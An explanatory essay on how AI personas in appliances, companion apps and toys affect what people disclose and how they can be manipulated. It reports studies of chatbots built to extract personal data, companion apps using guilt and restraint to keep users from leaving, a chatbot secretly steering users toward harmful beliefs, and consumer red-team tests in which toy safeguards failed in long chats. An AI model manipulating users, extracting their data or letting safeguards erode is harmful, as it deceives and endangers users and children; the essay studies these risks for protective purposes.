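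*From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) also didn't support Moon's idea. In the study, a robot revealed either a little or a lot about itself while working with people on a task. The robot that revealed more spoke 745 words on average, compared with 610 for the other, but people didn't say significantly more to it or take more turns. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the wider research as mixed. One chatbot that talked about itself encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, while another disclosed deeply personal things without creating intimacy.

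There is better support for the claim that such talk makes people feel close, though feeling close to a device is evidently different from confiding in it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people felt closer to partners whose replies revealed more, but this explained only about 6% of the variation in closeness.

By contrast, the review *From robots to chatbots* describes a counseling chatbot with the opposite effect. People disclosed less to it when it had a humanlike visual cue, especially if its personality was introverted. This fits the judgment hypothesis, but people may also just find it hard to confide in a counselor that seems shy.

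### Personas change what people disclose

Some of the confusion may come from treating disclosure as a single quantity. In *How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents*, Sannon, Stoll and colleagues (2018) asked 441 people to describe a recent stressful experience in a plain survey, to a plain chatbot or to a chatbot with a persona. This design separates the effect of conversation from the effect of persona, which few studies do.

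People told the chatbot with a persona about fewer problems at home, but about more money problems and more long-running problems. They were also twice as likely to give it an answer with very little detail as they were with the other two. A maker might therefore conclude that the persona protected privacy if it measured only the length of answers, or the opposite if it counted only money problems. Since the chatbot with a persona differed from both of the others, the persona seems to have caused these differences, rather than the conversation. Sannon and colleagues call the study exploratory, so the patterns need to be replicated before anyone designs a product around them.

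A face can also change what people reveal. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) asked 178 people optional questions through a text chatbot represented by a stylized photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain circle. People gave longer and more detailed answers to the chatbot with the woman's photo, most clearly when it asked about their greatest fear.

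Schlögl also reports that 15.15% of those who saw the robot skipped or dodged at least one question, compared with 11.54% for the circle and 10% for the woman. These were ten, six and six of the 178 participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The longer answers about participants' greatest fears are better evidence for the rapport hypothesis, but appliances rarely ask that question.

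In the test closest to a household speaker, Cho and colleagues had 40 people talk to an Amazon Alexa about their work and personal lives. For half of them, it made quiet listening sounds such as "hm" and "go on" after pauses of 7 to 50 seconds. The program played these sounds on a schedule and couldn't understand anything people said.

People rated the Alexa that made these sounds a better listener (3.91 against 2.56 out of 10), but they didn't talk to it for longer or use more words. They did use more negative emotional words (0.70% of their words, against 0.40% with the silent version), a difference of about two words in a session of average length. Cho and colleagues tested four measures of disclosure, so the one significant result could be due to chance, as in the Milan washing machine study.

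The paper's abstract reports that the sounds led people to use more positive words, but the direct comparison with the silent version found no significant difference (*p* = 0.26). The claim is based on an indirect analysis in which people who thought Alexa was listening used more positive words. This may be because cheerful people rate a smart speaker more generously. People also rated their irritation higher with the sounds (3.70 out of 10) than with the silent version (2.25).

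A robot with similar listening sounds had similarly faint effects. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) compared three versions of the robot and found no significant overall difference in how much people revealed. A further test for a steady rise across the versions found weak upward trends in how much people revealed of information and feelings, but not of thoughts.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

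One proposed explanation is that personas increase disclosure on harmless topics and reduce it on sensitive ones, but the evidence is mixed. *Talking Like a Human* (Chethan Kumar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes two studies in which humanlike chatbots drew out more about shopping or academic matters, and two in which they drew out less about alcohol or personal finances. This pattern would suit appliances, because people would talk freely to Wanda about stains but not about debts. However, Sannon and colleagues found that people talked more about money problems when there was a persona, and in Stock's experiment the face had its clearest effect on the most personal question.

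For a thesis, Chethan Kumar had 30 people read scripted conversations with either a neutral chatbot or one that used humor, emojis and small talk, then rate how willing they would be to answer the chatbot's questions. The average rating was 3.69 out of 5 for the humanlike chatbot and 2.83 for the neutral one (*p* = 0.040). Because the thesis tested three hypotheses, the significance threshold was about 0.017, so Kumar reported no significant effect.

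The study was too small to show that the persona made no difference. By the thesis's own calculation, it needed 204 people. With 15 people in each group and that strict threshold, a comparison of the two averages would detect a true medium-sized effect only about one time in seven. Participants also only imagined answering, so the study didn't measure actual disclosure.

Another explanation is that humanlike looks and humanlike language have different effects. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, Chen, Li and Ham (2024) cite a 2015 study in which humanlike pictures made people more self-conscious and less forthcoming, while humanlike language made them more forthcoming. A talking washing machine usually has no face, so this would favor the rapport hypothesis. In their own experiment, which used an imagined scenario, people also reported being more willing to disclose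 to a chatbot with a humanlike style, but they were most willing when its look and style matched. A washing machine that talks like a person but doesn't look like one lacks that match, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

A name and an introduction may matter too. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people in a small experiment told more to a chatbot with a human name than to one called D12, though they expressed stronger emotions to D12. The researchers described the effects as modest, and very few people would believe an appliance that introduced itself as human.

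A meta-analysis could in principle establish a persona's average effect on disclosure. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) combined 21 quantitative studies to identify what leads people to disclose to health chatbots. More disclosure is often a success in that setting because describing symptoms is part of the task, which isn't true of using an oven. Even a precise average from health care wouldn't show how many people had told an appliance something they would regret.

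Together, the experiments show that particular cues sometimes increase or decrease how much people tell a device, usually by a small amount. They don't support a general claim that a persona makes people disclose more. A maker that removes a persona to protect privacy can't be sure that people will disclose less.

### A chatbot that asks for personal information

In most of these experiments, the researchers wanted people to feel comfortable. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when a chatbot is designed to collect personal information. They randomly assigned each of 502 people to a chatbot with one of four kinds of behavior, running on one of three language models. Participants chose their own topics and learned the study's purpose only afterwards.

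| What the chatbot did | Personal information collected | People caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted normally | Least, usually almost none | 3 |
| Asked openly for personal details | Most | 16 |
| Answered the user's request, then asked | About as much as the open approach | 17 |
| Answered, sympathized, told relatable stories, then asked | Less than the two above, but more than normal chat | 4 |

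The last column covers 40 people who admitted giving false information and whose answers contradicted records the researchers could check. The researchers also counted obviously made-up details as false, such as a request to be called "Mr. T".

Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the clear winner, although it didn't collect the most personal information, because people noticed what the other two were doing. They complained that those chatbots asked for too much, rated them as riskier for privacy, and often gave them false or vague answers. One person said it felt like an interrogation. But people trusted the sympathetic chatbot as much as the normal one, found its questions about as relevant, and rarely reported lying to it.

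The last two rows are the most useful comparison for device personas. Both chatbots answered the user's request and then asked for personal details, and they asked about equally often. They differed mainly in that one also offered sympathy and stories, which made people less suspicious and more truthful, but they gave fewer details. A persona may therefore do more to lower people's guard than to make them talkative. Lowering their guard is closer to causing overdisclosure than getting them to talk a lot is, because people can't decide whether they approve of a device collecting information if they don't notice it.

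Some people resisted, including a few who found the chatbot's relatable stories inauthentic and one who told it, "You don't need it. You're just an AI". An oven that asks about someone's job would probably get this reaction more often, since there is even less reason for an oven to ask.

Asking for personal information mattered at least as much as warmth. The normal chatbot rarely asked for any and received almost none, while over 90% of people gave some to the chatbots that did ask. Zhan and colleagues also tried a web form that offered a more personalized chat in exchange for personal details, and only 24% of people provided any. The form asked once and the chatbots kept asking, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. The results still suggest that appliances, with or without a persona, shouldn't ask personal questions that the task doesn't require.

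The researchers told participants the study's true purpose at the end and let them withdraw their data. A future study could measure overdisclosure directly by comparing how many people withdraw their data after talking to a plain device with how many do so after talking to one with a persona.

### From the microphone to storage

A household device differs from these chatbots because it can hear people who aren't talking to it. Suppose someone tells a kitchen oven, "Keep the lasagna warm until nine, Dad's back in the hospital with his heart." The oven needs to know only that it should keep the food warm and when to stop. What happens to the rest depends on the product, but a typical path has five stages:

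1. **Waiting.** The microphone picks up sound continuously while software checks it for the phrase that wakes the assistant. If the software mishears, it starts recording a conversation that nobody addressed to the oven.
2. **Sending.** Many devices lack the computing power to interpret speech and send the audio to the company's servers. Cho and colleagues found that this was how Alexa speakers handled most of their data. Newer devices can do more at home.
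3. **Interpreting.** Software turns the audio into text, and a language model picks out the instruction. The audio also carries the speaker's tone and any voices in the background, which a plain transcript would leave out.
4. **Acting.** The oven holds its temperature until nine. After that, it no longer needs even the instruction.
5. **Keeping.** The company may delete everything, or it may keep the audio, the transcript, the instruction or a note that the user's father has heart trouble.

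The oven's persona has little effect on most of this path. An accidental recording captures whatever people were saying to each other, regardless of the persona, although an oven that answers to "Wanda" could make more of these recordings in a home where someone has that name. The persona matters mainly before the first stage, if it encourages someone to mention the hospital at all.

The father isn't in the room and hasn't agreed to anything. Zhan and colleagues also saw people reveal details about friends and relatives in the chats they studied. In a kitchen, the microphone can also pick up what other people say.

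The laboratory results are harder to apply to homes, where other people are present. Laban and colleagues recorded people in a soundproof room and told them that the speaker had no connection to Google. In the Alexa study, the researcher left the room to give participants privacy. Someone at home may say less because a teenager is listening, whatever the device's persona, or may forget the device is there and say much more.

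People also tend to keep a device's default settings. Campbell, Sheikho Al Jasem and Shrestha (2026), in *Negotiating Privacy with Smart Voice Assistants*, surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 who had used a voice assistant. Daily users tended to see more benefit relative to risk than people who rarely used one. Campbell and colleagues note that privacy settings are often hidden in menus or written in technical language, so young people may accept them without endorsing them. The survey can't show whether frequent use reduced people's worry or whether less worried people used assistants more. In either case, the people who talk to a device most may be the least inclined to look for a way to delete what it has stored.

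### Limiting the data or the character

Privacy specialists have an alternative to changing the persona, called data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the information that the task needs. To compare the two remedies, it helps to separate how much people say from how much the company keeps:

private remarks kept = private remarks the task didn't need × share of them that the company keeps

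Suppose a household makes 100 such remarks a year to a plain oven and 120 to one with a persona. These figures are invented, and the increase is larger than the experiments suggest, which favors the critics of personas.

| | Company keeps everything | Company keeps 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Oven with a persona | 120 remarks | 6 remarks |
| Plain oven | 100 remarks | 5 remarks |

Removing the persona reduces the number of remarks the company keeps by 20, compared with 114 for limiting storage. Once storage is limited, removing the persona reduces the number by only one more. The two measures would be equally effective only if the persona made people say 20 times as much as they would without it, and no experiment described here found an effect close to that size.

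Cho and colleagues' Alexa program shows that a device can seem attentive without retaining anything. It didn't record or process what people said, so the researchers used a separate recorder to study the conversations. An oven would need to interpret requests, but it could extract the instruction and delete the rest. For example, it could store the fact that a daughter is vegetarian without keeping a recording of the argument in which she said so.

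Deleting data is only a partial remedy, however. A company can use a remark as soon as it hears it, for instance by offering ready meals to someone who mentions a hospital visit, and deleting the remark afterwards doesn't undo the sale. Buyers also can't easily check what a device stores, whereas they can hear whether it has a persona. And some data is useful to the household, such as a record of past faults that helps explain a new one.

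The two remedies also overlap for the most developed personas. A device can have a name and a dry sense of humor without remembering anything, but it can't talk about a shared past without stored records of it. The washing machine that mentioned how tired its user sounded last Tuesday must have stored either a recording of that person's voice or a judgment about it. A strict limit on data would rule out that remark even if the maker kept the rest of the character.

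The remark about Tuesday is unsettling, but it shows the user that the machine has been storing data. A machine without a persona could store the same data without making any such remark. If the maker removed the remark but kept the data, the user would be less informed.

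## Whether a persona makes manipulation easier

A washing machine that can detect when its user is tired can offer a quieter spin, which is a service to the user. It can also wait until the user is tired, and so less likely to argue, to promote the maker's expensive detergent. That pitch might be ordinary persuasion or manipulation, depending on how the machine makes it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

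Persuasion can work by giving people reasons to weigh for themselves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) explains that manipulation avoids that scrutiny, often while hiding what the influencer wants. An owner can check a reason such as "This detergent works in cold water, so you could skip the hot wash", but "I chose this one for you, and I'd be hurt if you didn't try it" gives the owner nothing to check.

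Manipulation doesn't have to be secret, though secrecy makes it harder to resist. Smith and colleagues define manipulation by AI systems as covert, but a machine that begs openly hides very little. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, argues that manipulative design can work even on people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

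A rough test for manipulation is whether the device's pitch still gives a good reason once the persona is removed. Even good advice can be given manipulatively. A washing machine that makes its owner feel guilty about running it at night is manipulating that person, even if running it at noon is better for the power grid.

### How a character could be used

A character gives a machine apparent feelings that the owner could hurt, favors that the owner could repay and a relationship that the owner could lose. Suppose Wanda's maker wants to sell a service plan:

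1. Wanda says she enjoys laundry nights. The owner knows that she is a washing machine but gets into the habit of answering politely.
2. Wanda mentions small favors, such as keeping the spin quiet. People did more work for a computer that had helped them in the 1997 experiment, so the owner may feel a slight debt.
3. Wanda brings up things they have been through together, such as the week of the muddy football kit.
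4. Wanda offers the plan and says she would hate to forget all this if the owner doesn't renew. Saying no now seems unkind and ungrateful, and it would end something.

The most speculative concern is that a company could threaten to delete a chatbot's memories or persona unless the user pays. Joshi and colleagues warn of this, but they had not seen any chatbot do it. They do show that people can feel such a loss. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

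### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The best evidence on these tactics comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

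The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged which of the 200 replies collected from each app were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, had no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

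About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% described restraining the user.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with 3,458 US adults (they give 3,300 in their abstract). In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye, as instructed. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines drawn from the apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

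In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The experiment used a more neutral goodbye for comparison, and its results are in the last column of the table.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
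| A teaser: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative lines kept people engaged significantly longer. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after the teaser. The ratio is so large partly because people sent almost nothing after a polite goodbye. In absolute terms, the teaser led people to send a little over three extra messages and stay 82 seconds longer.

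People also rated how they felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the teaser. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which suggests that some people sent a quick complaint and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could assign the lines but not the emotions.

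Many people stayed polite while trying to leave. Among 250 people who replied to a manipulative message, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. When Jessie pleaded, one person replied, "You take care of yourself too".

These results only partly support the worry about Wanda. Pleading depends heavily on a persona, yet it added the least time and the fewest messages, and guilt played no detectable part. The teaser worked best, and a machine without a persona could deliver it. But fifteen minutes may be too short to make anyone feel guilty, and an owner would have years with Wanda. The researchers also didn't test a version of Jessie without a persona, so we can't tell how much her character contributed.

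The risk to the company also depends on the tactic. People rated all five lines as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but only restraint, pleading and demanding an answer significantly increased their intent to leave. If real customers react the same way, complaints and cancellations will discourage the crudest tactics but not the teaser, which is the most effective.

### Which dark patterns need a persona

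Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine people's autonomy or well-being. Joshi and colleagues reviewed existing lists of them and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots, in five categories. They didn't sort the patterns by whether each needs a persona, but readers can try to do so from the descriptions.

| Category | Needs a persona | Possible without one, but a persona may help | A persona matters little |
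|---|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | None | Coaxing out extra information; promising to keep a secret | 7, such as saving every chat by default |
| Misleading design | Faking empathy; impersonating real people | Marketing a chatbot as something it is not | 5, such as hiding the way out of a conversation |
| Engagement | None | None | 4, such as rewards for logging in every day |
| False social connection | Cute characters; pretending to have experiences; playing on emotions | Excessive agreement; shaming; personalized emotional appeals; targeting vulnerable moments | None |
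| Money | None | High-pressure selling; charging people to avoid a loss | 7, such as disguised ads |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **23** |

Some of these placements are debatable. Websites can shame people without using a character, although shaming might seem to need one. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of a button that reads "No, I like paying full price".

By this count, removing the persona would eliminate 5 patterns, might weaken another 9 and would leave 23 largely unchanged. But the number of patterns is a poor measure of harm. A disguised ad might cost someone the price of a box of detergent, while exploiting a lonely person's emotions could do much more harm.

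The list also includes hypothetical chatbot behavior. For example, Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies were targeting people at vulnerable moments. They accept that some users enjoy pretend experiences but think designers should never play on users' emotions.

### Nobody says goodbye to a dishwasher

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps because these apps sell an emotional relationship. They contrast the apps with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose interactions they describe as neutral and transactional. A washing machine differs from a companion app even more. The owner asks when to run the wash, gets an answer, and walks away without saying goodbye.

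In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after a five-minute chat as after 15 minutes, so manipulation doesn't require a long relationship. But five minutes is still much longer than people would normally talk to a dishwasher. Dishwasher makers also have less reason to prolong a conversation, because they earn nothing from it unless it leads to a sale. Companion apps earn money from ads, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they gain from keeping people there.

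The findings are more likely to apply when owners refuse something, for example by turning down a service plan, buying another brand of detergent or asking a device to stop talking. A machine could make any of these refusals uncomfortable, even though none of them involves a goodbye. The anxious washing machine in Milan objected when people chose a bad time, and some toys object when a child leaves.

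An appliance owner also has less power to punish the maker than an app user, who can delete the app in seconds if they find Jessie creepy. Someone who finds Wanda creepy has already paid for a heavy machine that may last ten years, so their decision to switch brands costs the maker nothing until they need a new one.

### What home assistants sell

The motive to manipulate users is stronger for a home assistant that can take shopping orders. Amazon makes the assistant, runs the store and sells the advertising. Its company-wide advertising revenue grew from $2.95 billion in 2016 to $78 billion a year, according to *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* (Rijo, 2026).

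Shopping through the assistant is already common. Amazon says its Alexa for Shopping service had over 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). By early November 2026, invited US customers could also text a contact named Alexa Shopping to buy or reorder products and track prices, and Amazon planned to add millions more within weeks. Amazon has not said whether the replies will contain ads, according to *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026).

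The devices are spreading around the home too. In October, Amazon (2026) introduced five, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display.

At the Japanese launch of Alexa+ that month, an Amazon manager asked Alexa what to take on a mountain hike. The list included rainwear, so the manager asked for recommendations and had Alexa add the second one to the cart. The manager then asked for a table for four at a favorite restaurant, and Alexa began checking availability. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) includes a transcript. 小島 (2026) reports in *Amazonが生成AI搭載の「Alexa+」を日本で提供開始、月額3000円でプライム会員は追加料金なし* that the Japanese service also connects to restaurant, food delivery and ticket companies.

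Alexa didn't put any emotional pressure on the manager to buy the rainwear. But the software that decides which jackets to offer, and in what order, has a lot of influence over what people buy, with or without a persona. A shopper at home may not be able to tell whether a jacket was offered second because it suits mountain weather or because someone paid for the position.

A persona could make that influence harder to notice. Amazon compares Alexa+ to an insightful friend, and people usually trust a friend's recommendation partly because the friend doesn't profit from it, but Amazon earns money when Alexa sells a jacket. The evidence here doesn't show that Amazon uses Alexa's character to push products, or that the Sweet style sells more than Brief. Amazon could compare sales between the styles, but it would have to account for customers choosing their own style.

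### Is the incentive the real cause?

One objection is that companies manipulate people because it is profitable, so regulators should change the incentives rather than restrict personas. The audit of companion apps offers some support for this. Like the other apps, Flourish gives users a warm companion, but its maker is a public benefit corporation that focuses on mental health and sold no premium extras at the time. None of the 200 Flourish replies in the audit was manipulative, so a persona evidently doesn't have to lead to manipulation.

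But Flourish is only one app, and the rates for the other five don't follow a simple commercial pattern. Chai carries ads but had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika, which has no ads, had more than twice Chai's rate.

Manipulation can also arise without anyone planning to profit from it. Joshi and colleagues point out that some dark patterns emerge from a language model's behavior rather than a designer's decision. A persona can be part of the cause if, for example, a company asks for an affectionate character and gets one that sulks when people leave, as affectionate characters in human writing sometimes do.

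Even when the incentive is the cause, removing a tool can help. The size of the benefit depends on what the company does next:

regretted purchases = sales pitches × share that lead to a regretted purchase

In an invented example, Wanda makes 20 pitches a year, and 6% of them lead to a purchase that the owner regrets. With a plain voice, 4% do. Removing the persona therefore reduces regretted purchases from 1.2 to 0.8 a year. But if the maker responds by raising the number of pitches to 30, regretted purchases return to 1.2 a year, and the owner hears ten more pitches.

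Removing the persona therefore works best if the company has no easy substitute for it. Extra sales pitches are a fairly poor substitute, because people notice them and get annoyed. A hidden change in the order of recommendations works better for the company because customers are less likely to notice it, which also makes it worse for them.

A regulator could also limit how companies use the character instead of removing it. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies clearly label paid recommendations and avoid referring to a user's bond with a chatbot when promoting a purchase. Wanda could then still joke about socks but would have to drop the persona when selling detergent.

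### Labeling manipulation as it happens

Another approach is to leave the manipulative system running but warn people about each tactic. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported testing this with 488 US adults, who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief. For instance, it might nudge someone asking how to manage money toward high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

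About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant words and showed an explanation of how the tactic might work and the hidden motive behind it.

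People rated how true they thought the harmful belief was on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Those without labels moved 15.3 points toward it, compared with 3.3 points for those with labels. That is a 78% reduction and a medium effect (*d* = 0.50). People with labels also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02).

Most of them didn't confront the chatbot. They questioned its motives or told it to stop manipulating them in fewer than 5% of their messages, and carried on without resistance in about 40%. The labels seem to have protected people mainly by changing how they interpreted the advice.

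Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment can't show whether labels help people judge when to trust a chatbot. Frequent warnings might make people reject honest advice as well. The researchers also tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so a single warning at the start might have produced much of the effect.

The biggest obstacle is detecting the tactics. The labels were accurate enough to use because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the researchers' software read the plan. An outside company wouldn't have access to those plans. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

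Labels would also be awkward on an appliance without a screen, since a spoken warning after every pitch would soon become tiresome. A simpler option, which Smith and colleagues suggest for future research, is to stop the manipulative reply before it reaches the user. A maker with access to the plan could do this, but would lose the sale.

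## Toys and companion devices, where the persona is the product

A washing machine can wash clothes without Wanda, but a talking teddy bear needs its character to be more than an ordinary teddy bear. Toys and companion devices are therefore the hard case for persona minimization. To keep someone company, they may need most of the cues that a washing machine can do without. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), an advisory from a US children's advocacy group, defines AI toys partly by their companionship, as chatbots in playthings designed to "communicate like a trusted friend".

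Such a product is also harder to compare with a plain version that does the same job. People have to judge whether each part of the character benefits the child or the lonely adult, or mainly benefits the maker.

Alyson Klein (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* that 49% of 1,004 surveyed parents had bought an AI toy or were considering one.

### What testers got a teddy bear to say

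The best-known tests come from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe buying four toys, one of which couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three were:

- **Kumma**, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, which ran on GPT-4o by default
- **Grok**, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to the chatbot of the same name
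- **Miko 3**, a $199 robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10, with a face on a screen

The researchers asked each toy where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations of 10 minutes to an hour. With the user's age set to 5, the rocket refused most of the questions about dangerous objects but suggested looking in a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 suggested where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma, which had no age setting, said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes also advised the user to ask an adult. When the researchers switched the bear to a different language model, it explained step by step how to strike a match.

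In short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge sexual questions or refer the user to an adult, but Kumma's safeguards failed in longer ones. In one conversation that began with talk of the cartoon character Peppa Pig, a researcher introduced a single sexual term. The bear explained it, asked what the user might enjoy, and then raised explicit ideas of its own. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

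Miko 3 avoided this problem partly because it usually treated each question as the start of a new conversation, so a user had little chance to lead it gradually into a forbidden subject. This also made it a duller companion, and a maker that gives a toy a better memory must also make sure its safeguards keep working through longer conversations.

These tests show what the toys can do, but not how often they do it with children. The testers were adults who knew which subjects to try, and the toys gave different answers on different attempts. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the same way. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that studies children and technology, found that 27% of the toy outputs in its own tests were inappropriate for children, but that figure also depends on what the testers chose to ask.

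FoloToy suspended sales after the 2025 report and changed the bear after an internal safety audit, according to Combs (2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access because the company had broken OpenAI's rules, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

The repair seems to have lasted. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Other toys did worse. A plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a rigorous review after the first. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit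 conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the flagged products.

### A well-filtered toy can still be hard to leave

When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if the user left, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away." A content filter would probably pass this sentence, since it mentions nothing dangerous or obscene. The answer is a problem because the persona presents the toy as having feelings that a child should look after.

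| Toy in PIRG's 2025 tests | Dangerous or sexual subjects | When the user wanted to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Gave the most information, and became explicit in long chats | Said that was fine and that it would be there later |
| Curio's Grok | Mostly refused or changed the subject | Sometimes said a cheerful goodbye, sometimes "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed a game |
| Miko 3 | Mostly referred the user to an adult | Sometimes offered to come along, looked scared or professed how much it enjoyed the user's company |

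The bear with the weakest safeguards was the easiest to leave, while the robot that usually sent children to an adult protested the most when they tried to leave. Three toys are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a maker can solve one problem and still have the other. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, also had a strong persona, remembering details about a child and bringing them up weeks later. But it couldn't improvise an explicit reply, because it chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared.

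A toy's awkward response to a goodbye may be accidental. When a researcher told Miko 3, "I want to play with my friends", it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company intended this to keep children with the robot. Miko 3 may have just matched the word "play" to a song.

But the maker has a reason to keep children using the toy. Miko 3 gave out "gems" for daily use. After each exchange, it showed four suggestions on its screen, and the last was sometimes for content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription. Common Sense Media describes other toys that offer constant companionship but limit free use to 30 hours a month. When a child uses up those hours, a parent has to pay or explain why the companion has stopped talking.

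In the farewell study of adult companion apps, clingy replies kept people chatting longer. The toy tests can't show whether such replies have the same effect on a five-year-old, who may find it harder to refuse than an adult would, or may just drop the toy and run off.

Makers can fix this without removing the character. Curio's rocket sometimes replied to a goodbye with "Catch you later, space explorer", which stays in character and lets the child end the conversation.

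### Children at play, and where their words go

Adult testers can't show how a small child behaves with these toys. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a study in which University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with one of them. When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad," the toy misheard, answered that it was a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next.

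The basic fault was in the speech recognition, but the persona made it worse. A toy that presents itself as a friend invites a child to confide in it, and a character that is always happy responds cheerfully even when it hasn't understood. Saying "I didn't hear that. Can you tell me again?" would have given the child another chance, and a warm character could say it as easily as a plain one.

Fourteen children are enough to reveal a problem that happens often, but not to rule out a rare one. If one child in 100 reacted badly to a toy, the chance of seeing at least one such child would be:

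1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13%

Researchers would need about 300 children for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and they would still miss any effect that took months to appear.

Privacy failures have already happened on a larger scale. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that two security researchers had used an ordinary Google account to enter a web portal for Bondu, a talking stuffed toy, and found about 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations. The toy's maker closed the portal after the researchers reported the problem.

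However, a toy can leak private recordings without having a persona. In 2017, a badly secured database exposed over two million voice messages from CloudPets, stuffed animals that relayed recordings between children and their relatives but had no conversational character. A chatty toy can make a leak worse by getting children to say more, but the security failure is the same.

Parental controls can fail too. Murray and colleagues used Miko 3 for over an hour in one week, but its app showed only 19 minutes. The time limits in its paid plan applied to part of the phone app, not to the robot. A parent who relied on either feature would have wrongly believed that the child's time with the robot was under control.

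### New York and California suspend sales

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on chatbot toys on November 24, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits making, distributing or selling children's toys in the state if they have a built-in "AI companion". According to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026), the ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under. It takes effect on February 22, 2027, the 90th day after signing, which is too late for the 2026 holiday season, and expires five years later.

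The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation and doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. But the enforcement clause applies to "operators", which the law defines as those who operate or provide the AI companion in a toy. Hughes reports that the ban covers online and physical retailers, so a court may have to decide whether a shop that only stocks the toy is an operator.

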